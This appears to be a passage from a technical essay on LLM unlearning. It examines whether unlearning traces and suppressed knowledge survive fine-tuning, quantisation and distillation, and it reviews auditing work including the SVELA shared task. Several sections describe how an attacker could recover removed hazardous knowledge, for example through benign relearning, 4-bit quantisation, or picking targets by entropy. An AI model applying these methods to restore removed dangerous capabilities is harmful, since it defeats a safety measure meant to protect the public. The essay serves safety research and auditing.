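After unlearning, people may fine-tune a model for a new task, compress it to save memory, or train another model to imitate it. It is not known whether the trace survives any of these steps. Chen and colleagues call the trace "persistent", but they tested only models that had not been changed since unlearning, and no later study appears to have tested for the trace after such changes. There is much more evidence about the suppressed *knowledge*, which often comes back.

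### Two meanings of survival

Suppose a company fine-tunes RMU-unlearned Yi-34B on customer-service conversations, and someone already has a classifier that separates the original Yi-34B from its unlearned copy. The trace survives in one sense if this classifier still works on the company's model. It survives in a weaker sense if someone could train a new classifier to separate the company's model from an original Yi-34B given the same fine-tuning.

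In both cases the fine-tuned original has to be part of the test, because otherwise the classifier may only be detecting the fine-tuning.

An outsider mostly cares whether the old classifier still works, because they are unlikely to have both of the fine-tuned models needed to train a new one. If the old classifier fails, the difference between the models may still exist in a changed form that only a new classifier would detect.

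### Fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can restore forgotten material that the new training data doesn't contain, an effect researchers call benign relearning. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using TOFU's fictitious authors. They made a Llama-2-7B model trained on all 200 authors unlearn ten of them, then fine-tuned it on one of two harmless sets of questions. One set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded much like the forgotten questions.

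After the first kind of fine-tuning, the model never produced the forgotten names when asked the original questions, even though the training data mentioned them. After the second kind, it produced as many as 80% of them, probably eight names out of ten. A model trained without the ten authors produced none of the names after either kind, so the unlearned model must still have stored them.

Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had mostly suppressed the standard wording of the answer and had affected the name at the end much less. When they supplied the opening words, the unlearned model completed the sentence with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similar questions restored the wording, and the names came back with it.

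A text-based classifier can detect unlearning by learning how it changes a model's wording. If later fine-tuning restores the old wording, the classifier can no longer use that clue, and the knowledge returns at the same time.

The effect also occurs with material other than invented authors. After Zephyr-7B had unlearned WMDP's biology texts through gradient ascent, fine-tuning on material without the answers brought its performance on five test questions almost back to the original level in about 24 steps. In another experiment, after Llama-2-7B had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, fine-tuning on "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much as fine-tuning on text about the books did. So a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model for an unrelated purpose might partly undo the unlearning by accident.

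### Would the trace fade at the same time?

Suppose the original and unlearned models get exactly the same fine-tuning, and let $\mathbf{d}_t$ be the difference between their weights after t steps. If the difference is small and the training is ordinary gradient descent with learning rate η, then

$$\mathbf{d}_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H)\,\mathbf{d}_t$$

where I is the identity matrix and H describes the curvature of the fine-tuning loss. Along a direction with curvature λ, the share of the difference left after t steps is about $(1-\eta\lambda)^t$. If ηλ is 0.01, 100 steps leave 37% of it. If ηλ is 0.0001, they leave 99%.

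Curvature tends to be high in directions that strongly affect the model's predictions on the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning should therefore repair the parts of the unlearning edit that matter for its own data, and leave most of the rest alone. (Real training uses more complicated optimisers and the difference may not be small, so this is only a rough guide.)

On this account, fine-tuning on ordinary chat should gradually remove a trace in chat answers. Fine-tuning on text that resembles the forget set might instead restore the forgotten knowledge and stop the garbled answers about it, but have little effect on a faint trace in answers on unrelated topics such as cooking. The knowledge would then return and the trace disappear at different times, or one of these might never happen.

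The trace in the activations might also outlast the trace in the text. In RMU-unlearned Zephyr-7B, the difference in the activations has little effect on the text, so fine-tuning has little to correct.

There is good evidence that a model can retain knowledge that its outputs don't show. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities, until their outputs showed almost no difference in either language. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Before that fine-tuning, a text-based classifier would have had very little to distinguish the two models by, so the disappearance of a trace doesn't mean that the knowledge is gone.

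### Marks of a model's origin last longer

Some fingerprints survive a great deal of fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues recognise related models by the order of their hidden units, which lasts because nothing in fine-tuning pushes the units to rearrange. But unlearning doesn't rearrange them either, so this fingerprint can't be used to detect unlearning.

Some of a parent model's tendencies evidently survive fine-tuning too, since the provenance test by Nikolić and colleagues depends on them. But those tendencies come from the parent's whole training, which may cover trillions of tokens. The NPO runs in the main study lasted only 140 steps, so equally little training might remove the trace they left.

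### Rounding the weights

Quantisation rounds each weight to one of a small number of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, a different group from the one that introduced NPO, write the rule for a block of weights **w** stored with N bits each as

$$Q(\mathbf{w}) = \Delta\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|\mathbf{w}|}{2^{N-1}}$$

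Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.08, and unlearning has moved another weight from 0.031 to 0.032. With 4 bits, the step Δ is 0.01 and both values round to 0.03, so the edit disappears. With 8 bits, the step is 0.000625, and the two values round to about 0.0313 and 0.0319, so most of the edit survives.

Developers usually keep unlearning edits small to protect the model's other abilities, so quantisation can easily round the edits away. Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Models unlearned with a retain loss kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, but 83% after 4-bit quantisation. In one test on the novels, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, a 2026 paper, argues that 8-bit steps are often fine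 enough to preserve the edits.

If 4-bit quantisation makes an unlearned model almost the same as the quantised original, the trace should fade along with the unlearning. Rounding does not depend on what a weight does, so it would remove small edits whether they suppress knowledge or cause side effects.

Rounding wouldn't remove all of the changes from unlearning, however, because even a small change can move a weight across a nearby rounding boundary. If unlearning moves many weights by a tenth of a rounding step, about one in ten will round to a different value, one whole step away. A new classifier might still find a difference, even if it no longer looks like the one the old classifier learned.

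The size of the edits probably matters a lot. With the common Adam optimiser, one training step changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000007 for NPO on Zephyr-7B and 0.00007 on Qwen2.5-14B. Over 140 training steps, a weight could change by up to about 0.001 in Zephyr, which is a tenth of a 4-bit step in the example above, and about 0.01 in Qwen, which is a full step. The NPO trace might therefore fade in a 4-bit Zephyr-7B but survive in a 4-bit Qwen, although the actual changes are likely to be smaller than these limits and the size of a 4-bit step varies from block to block.

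The location of the edits also matters. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) counts how many edits to Llama-3.2-1B are at least half a 4-bit step. It finds more edits of this size in the chosen layers when unlearning concentrates on those layers than when unlearning spreads small changes over the whole model. RMU changes only three layers, so its trace could be harder to remove by rounding than that of a gentle NPO run.

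Other unlearned models would probably stay recognisable for more obvious reasons. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO without a retain loss leave LLaMA2-7B with severely damaged general abilities after 4-bit quantisation. It also presents a method whose forgetting survives 4-bit quantisation, so that method's side effects may survive too.

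*TRACE* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It describes an attack that reconstructs forgotten text from a signal in the unlearned model. For LLaMA2-7B after NPO, the overlap between the reconstructed and the true text (ROUGE-L) was 0.958 at full precision and 0.951 after 4-bit quantisation. Removing 10% of the weights, another way of compressing a model, gave 0.950. Removing many more weakened the attack but also the unlearning.

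At least one signal in an NPO-unlearned model survives moderate compression. But the attack aims to recover the forgotten text, and quantisation itself can help restore forgotten knowledge. The attack could therefore score highly after quantisation even if the trace in the model's other answers is fading.

### Training a new model on the outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher. Lee and colleagues unlearned a capability with one of three methods, including RMU, then used the result to teach a new model of the same design that started from random weights. The student's loss was

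$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_t\sum_i p_i(x_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_i(x_{<t})}{q_i(x_{<t})}\right]$$

where $p_i(x_{<t})$ and $q_i(x_{<t})$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token i after reading the first part of a text x. The students behaved like their unlearned teachers, but they were much slower to relearn the capability when fine-tuned on it. In some cases they were almost as slow as a model that had never had it.

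Distillation could have the opposite effect on the trace from fine-tuning on text like the forget set. The student doesn't acquire the teacher's hidden knowledge, but its distillation loss reaches zero only if it copies all of the teacher's probabilities, including any oddities that unlearning caused. A student that imitates its teacher well should therefore also show the trace in its text.

How much of the trace a distilled student inherits would depend on how accurately it copies its unlearned teacher. If the student differs from the teacher more than the teacher differs from the original model, those differences could hide a faint trace, like the one RMU leaves in Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers. The training text matters too, because a student that sees little text about the forgotten topic may never learn to produce the teacher's strings of disconnected words, which are the easiest clue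 to detect.

Detection is harder for the old activation-based classifier when the student starts from random weights, because the student develops its own internal representations. But some of these classifiers worked on other model families, so they might also work on a student.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging a copy of the unlearned model and using distillation to repair it:

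$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β scales it, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. For WMDP, they used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and β = 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. The repaired model was more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. They suspect they trained it on too little text, an amount equal to 0.015% of the original training data. An incomplete repair like this could leave a new mark on the model's writing, and a classifier might mistake that mark for a trace of unlearning or miss the real trace because of it.

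### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful experiment would be to fine-tune the original and unlearned models identically, on the same examples in the same order, and test both after perhaps 0, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. Each test would measure how much knowledge had returned and how well the old classifier and a newly trained one each worked.

Two ratios would put knowledge and detectability on comparable scales:

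$$R_t = \frac{k_t-k_0}{k_t^{\text{orig}}-k_0}, \qquad S_t = \frac{a_t-0.5}{a_0-0.5}$$

$k_t$ is the unlearned model's score on questions about the forgotten topic after t steps, and $k_t^{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's score at the same point. $a_t$ is the new classifier's accuracy on unrelated prompts. $R_t$ is the share of the lost knowledge that has returned, and $S_t$ is the share of the detectable signal that remains.

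RMU-unlearned Yi-34B would be a good model to start with, because its text has a clear trace that isn't just broken writing. It scores 30.8% on biosecurity, against the original's 74.0%. If fine-tuning raised its score to 52.4% while the original's stayed the same, half of the lost knowledge would have returned. If the new classifier's accuracy on chat fell from 87.5% to 68.7% at the same time, half of the signal would be left. Zephyr-7B would be suitable only for testing activations, since its chat answers have no detectable trace.

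If $S_t$ fell as $R_t$ rose with every kind of fine-tuning data, the trace and the suppression would probably depend on the same changes to the weights. If all the knowledge returned and $S_t$ stayed close to 1, the two would be largely separate. The researchers should try at least ordinary chat, code and text phrased like the forget set, because the curvature argument predicts a different result for each.

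They would also need to fine-tune two copies of the *original* with the examples in different orders, because a classifier might tell even these apart. If it did so with 60% accuracy, 60% would be a fairer baseline than the 50% in the formula for $S_t$.

Testing at several points during fine-tuning is important because Yoon and colleagues found that recovery rises and falls. For some comparisons, they reported the highest value, which avoids missing a peak but can overstate recovery if the peak is due to chance. Publishing the whole curve would avoid both problems.

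*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) scores 150 unlearned models on 20 measures of forgetting, then repeats the scoring after 4-bit quantisation and after one pass of fine-tuning on the forget set. Trace detection could be added as another measure. The paper also filters out models that have lost too much general ability, which would be sensible here because a badly damaged model may stay recognisable even if the subtler trace disappears.

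The researchers could start with quantisation, which would take the least work. They could round the existing pairs of models to 8 and 4 bits, collect new answers and run the old classifiers on them without retraining. For distillation, they would train two students from the same random starting weights, one taught by the original model and the other by the unlearned one.

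## What can an attacker or an auditor do with a detected trace?

Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who searches many open-weight models for dangerous knowledge. Trying to extract it from every model would take a lot of work, so the attacker first looks for traces of unlearning and focuses on models that have them. A trace suggests that a model once had knowledge its developer thought worth removing, and jailbreaks or a little fine-tuning can often bring such knowledge back.

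### When detection would help an attacker

Attackers who can train the most reliable classifier have little use for it, because training requires answers from the original model, and anyone who can get those answers can ask that model the dangerous question directly. For example, Yi-34B is public, so nobody needs to recover virology knowledge from an RMU-unlearned copy.

The developer may also have announced the unlearning. Removing dangerous knowledge is a safety measure, so developers have good reason to publicise it, and an announcement would probably name the topic, which a trace doesn't reveal. Developers have less reason to publicise deletions made for privacy or copyright, but an attacker who wants one person's address gains little from learning that a model has undergone unlearning.

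An attacker would gain the most from detection if a developer released only the unlearned weights, kept the original private and said nothing about unlearning. The attacker would then have to use a classifier trained on other models. This might work with activations, which anyone can read from open weights. Three of the four activation-based classifiers in the main study scored 94% to 99% on one another's models. No one has shown that a classifier trained on other models works with text.

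Even then, the attacker could skip detection and try to restore the knowledge in every model. Suppose one such attempt costs c, testing a model for a trace costs d, and the test flags a share f of the models. Testing first saves money if

$$d + fc < c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad d < (1-f)\,c$$

In the earlier example of a search through 1,000 models, the test flagged 68, of which 19 had undergone unlearning. The attacker would make 68 attempts instead of 1,000, so testing would save computing time overall if each test took less than about 93% of the computing time of an attempt. False alarms matter less here than in an audit, because the attacker only wastes some computing time, while an auditor might wrongly accuse a company.

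Testing for a trace before trying to recover forgotten knowledge could save an attacker little work. Yoon and colleagues restored forgotten biology answers in Zephyr-7B with about 24 steps of fine-tuning, so attempting recovery may take little more work than running the test.

### Finding the forgotten topic

An attacker who has found an unlearned model still needs to know what it has forgotten. Chen and colleagues propose a second step that judges whether a given prompt belongs to the forgotten domain. It uses four statistics of the model's next-token probabilities $p_i$:

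$$H = -\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad P_{\max} = \max_i p_i, \qquad M_k = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p_i$$

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

H is the entropy, $P_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely token, and $M_k$ is the total probability of the k most likely tokens. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS, measures how far the probabilities are from those of the original model, $q_i$, and is zero if the two are identical.

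Suppose the unlearned model gives three candidate words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the original gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The unlearned model's highest probability is 0.6, and its two highest sum to 0.9. Using natural logarithms, its entropy is 0.90, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' distributions is 0.125.

The reference values for the test come from NPO-unlearned Zephyr-7B, and Chen and colleagues report an accuracy above 70%. They give no thresholds, so it is unclear how the four numbers lead to a decision. These are the averages for the three versions of Zephyr-7B:

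| Version | Prompts | Entropy | Top probability | Top-k mass | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WMDP | 1.963 | 0.621 | 0.993 | 0.609 |
| | MMLU | 3.374 | 0.406 | 0.965 | 0.334 |
| After RMU | WMDP | 3.875 | 0.542 | 0.858 | 0.590 |
| | MMLU | 3.484 | 0.391 | 0.962 | 0.325 |
| After NPO | WMDP | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.122 |
| | MMLU | 0.463 | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.182 |

After NPO, the model is almost certain of its next token on forget-relevant prompts, but RMU raises the entropy on WMDP prompts above the entropy on MMLU prompts in all four models. An attacker who treats low entropy as a sign of forgetting would therefore tend to pick the wrong prompts in an RMU-unlearned model, and so would need to know which method the developer used.

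Using low entropy for NPO is also a problem because all four original models, including Zephyr-7B, already have lower entropy on WMDP prompts than on MMLU prompts. The two benchmarks differ in subject and, in the main experiment, in format, since only the MMLU prompts include answer choices. Some of the accuracy above 70% could therefore come from telling the benchmarks apart. Running the same test on the original models would show how much.

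The divergence values can't be right as described, because the original's divergence from itself isn't zero. On WMDP prompts it is even higher than the RMU-unlearned copy's. Chen and colleagues can't have used one of the other two versions as the reference by mistake, because that version's value would be zero. The value for RMU-unlearned Yi-34B on WMDP, 0.864, also exceeds 0.693, the maximum with natural logarithms, so they must have used another base or another formula. The values for NPO-unlearned Qwen2.5-14B exactly match the original's and are no more reliable.

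The attacker's level of access to the model would also limit the method. A service that returns probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens reveals the top probability and the total for those 20, but allows only a rough estimate of the entropy. Calculating the divergence requires the original model, and an attacker who had that would not need to recover anything.

A detector that is right 70% of the time on single prompts could still be useful to an attacker who asked many questions about each subject. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 21 questions would be right about 97% of the time, which would leave one or two false leads across MMLU's 57 subjects. But ordinary exam scores might work just as well. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's virology score to about the level of guessing, so an attacker could look for subjects in which an otherwise capable model does unusually badly.

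### A trace is not proof of deletion

Chen and colleagues also suggest that trace detection could help outside auditors verify that a developer has removed personal data, copyrighted text or unsafe instructions. A trace can be evidence that the developer ran an unlearning procedure, but not that the model has lost the knowledge. For example, the text-based classifier recognises more than 99% of answers from Zephyr-7B unlearned with NPO, yet that model's cybersecurity score fell only from 44.44% to 37.09%.

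A developer who retrained the model without the unwanted data would have fully complied, but the model would have no trace of approximate unlearning. If auditors treated a trace as evidence of compliance, this developer could fail the audit, while one whose clumsy, ineffective edit left a trace could pass.

Trace detection seems better suited to the narrower job of checking which of two known models a company is serving. Suppose a company shows an auditor both the original model and the unlearned copy, and promises to serve only the copy. The auditor can train a classifier on answers from both, then use it to check which one the public service is running. This is close to the task in the main study, and the auditor can ask about the forgotten topic, where accuracy is above 90% for every model. If the company compresses the model before serving it, the auditor would need to check that compression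 doesn't affect the classifier.

### Verifying individual deletions: SVELA

Someone who has asked a company to delete their data wants to know whether the model has forgotten them in particular. *SVELA at EVALITA 2026* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared task that tested how well classifiers can answer this kind of question, held at an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. The organisers trained language models on biographies of fictional actors, then made them unlearn some of the material. Participants had to classify each item as retained, forgotten or never seen.

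The data covers 800 actors in Italian, Spanish, French and German, with 20 facts about each. In the first subtask, every fact about a person belongs to the same class, and the classifier judges the whole person. In the second, it judges each fact separately, and a model might have forgotten an actor's email address but retained their birthplace. The organisers used five unlearning methods on versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters. Participants submitted code, which the organisers also ran on models the participants hadn't seen.

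The score is macro-F1. For each class c, it combines the true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), then averages over the three classes:

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,TP_c}{2\,TP_c + FP_c + FN_c}, \qquad \text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_c F1_c$$

In the dataset, 64% of the facts are retained, 16% are forgotten and 20% were never seen. Guessing at random in these proportions would give each class an expected F1 about equal to its share. The macro-F1 would be about 0.333, because it averages three shares that add up to 1. Always answering "retained" would give a macro-F1 of 0.260.

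Eight teams registered, and four of them submitted papers describing their systems. These are their results on the first subtask, with the two guessing strategies added for comparison (assuming that the test data has the same proportions):

| Team or strategy | Macro-F1, 1B | Macro-F1, 3B | F1 for "forgotten", 1B | F1 for "forgotten", 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| priyam_saha17 | 0.343 | 0.356 | 0.172 | 0.177 |
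| MALTO | 0.336 | 0.353 | 0.174 | 0.171 |
| Eraserhead | 0.318 | 0.328 | 0.084 | 0.127 |
| ItaLib | 0.318 | 0.311 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.281 | 0.285 | 0.028 | 0.065 |
| Guessing in proportion | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Always "retained" | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0 | 0 |

All four teams beat a weak baseline, which averages the logits at each of 40 generated tokens and feeds the 40 averages to a simple classifier that mostly predicts "retained". The best system beat guessing labels in proportion to their frequency by only 0.010 on the smaller model and 0.023 on the larger one. Two of the teams did worse than this kind of guessing.

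The second subtask was harder. In *Eraserhead at SVELA*, Berta and Cerquitelli report scores of 0.288 and 0.284 for a classifier that uses entropy and other statistics of the logits. They conclude that these internal signals are useful for verification, but both scores are worse than guessing. In *MALTO at SVELA*, Munis, Sabato and colleagues report 0.323 for the smaller model. Their figures for the larger model are inconsistent, ranging from 0.320 in the text to an average of 0.332 in the table, but none beats guessing either.

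The teams had much more access to the models than an ordinary user has. Berta and Cerquitelli read the logits, and Munis and colleagues also used attention patterns and hidden states. In *Ita-Lib at SVELA*, Yassine, Ibrahim and Cagliero (2026) averaged the hidden states of the last four layers. They suggest that their classifier rarely identified the people a model had unlearned because unlearning had made them look like people it was never trained on.

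Their results don't support this explanation. The classifier for the smaller models was right 14% of the time when it predicted "forgotten", slightly less than the 16% expected from picking people at random. It was right 64% of the time when it predicted "retained", exactly the share of retained people. So the classifier apparently couldn't identify even retained knowledge, which Yassine and colleagues describe as well separated from the rest.

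Telling what a model knows from what it has never seen is surprisingly hard. One reason may be that the participants had the questions but apparently not the answers. The training data that Yassine and colleagues describe contains each person's name, language, topic and question. Without the correct birthplace, for example, a classifier can't check the model's answer and has to judge from signs such as confidence. A real person checking whether their own address was deleted would know the answer, which should make the task easier.

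The classifiers may also have relied on the people's names. In Munis and colleagues' development tests, their neural network did much worse when the training and validation data contained different people. When the same people appeared in both, it could learn which names went with which label instead of detecting what information the model had.

On the official test set, Munis and colleagues report their highest macro-F1 for a single unlearning method, 0.365, for preference optimization on the larger model. This method trains the model to give a set response, such as saying that it doesn't know, to questions about what it should forget. They suggest that the consistent response makes forgotten people easier to recognise, though the F1 for that class was only 0.197.

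SVELA therefore doesn't contradict the high accuracies in trace detection. All of its test models had undergone unlearning, so detecting this wouldn't help a participant decide which people the models had forgotten.

### Detecting particular unlearned texts

*Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces an auditing method called U-LiRA+ and reports that the method can still detect individual unlearned texts with very high confidence. The paper also describes attacks, with and without access to the model's internals, in which unlearning itself reveals more about the deleted texts. These attacks can help someone infer that a text was in the training data, or reconstruct it.

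This is more directly relevant to a deletion request than a trace is, because it concerns the text the person wanted removed. It also shows that an audit and an attack can use the same information. If a test sensitive enough to reassure someone that their data is gone finds something instead, it could help someone else recover that data.

### Defences that nobody has tested

In their preprint, Chen and colleagues recommend combining unlearning with random changes to the outputs, layers that mask the activations, and formal certification. They tested none of these against their classifiers, and no later study appears to have done so. The closest experiment is their test of paraphrasing, which barely lowered the classifiers' accuracy.

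Random changes to the outputs would probably delay detection more than prevent it. If they made half of RMU-unlearned Llama-3.1-8B's chat answers uninformative to the classifier, its accuracy would fall from 67.6% to 58.8%, and a reliable majority vote would need about 85 answers instead of 20. Enough noise to make the vote impractical might also make the answers much less useful.

Masking the activations could protect a model only while its developer controls how it runs. If the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can remove the masking layer or read the activations before they reach it. An observer without the weights usually can't see the activations either, so masking would mostly defend against people who already lack access to them.

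Certification is meant to provide evidence of deletion without relying on a trace. If a certificate guaranteed that the unlearned model's outputs were nearly indistinguishable from those of a model retrained without the forget set, it would also limit how well a classifier could tell those two models apart. A classifier could still distinguish the unlearned model from the original, which retains the knowledge. Approximate unlearning methods for large language models typically lack such guarantees.

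Chen and colleagues also suggest training models to refuse openly and explain why when someone asks about forgotten content. This would be more honest than producing nonsense, and it might leave less of a trace in other answers. An attacker would also learn from the refusal which topic the developer had removed.
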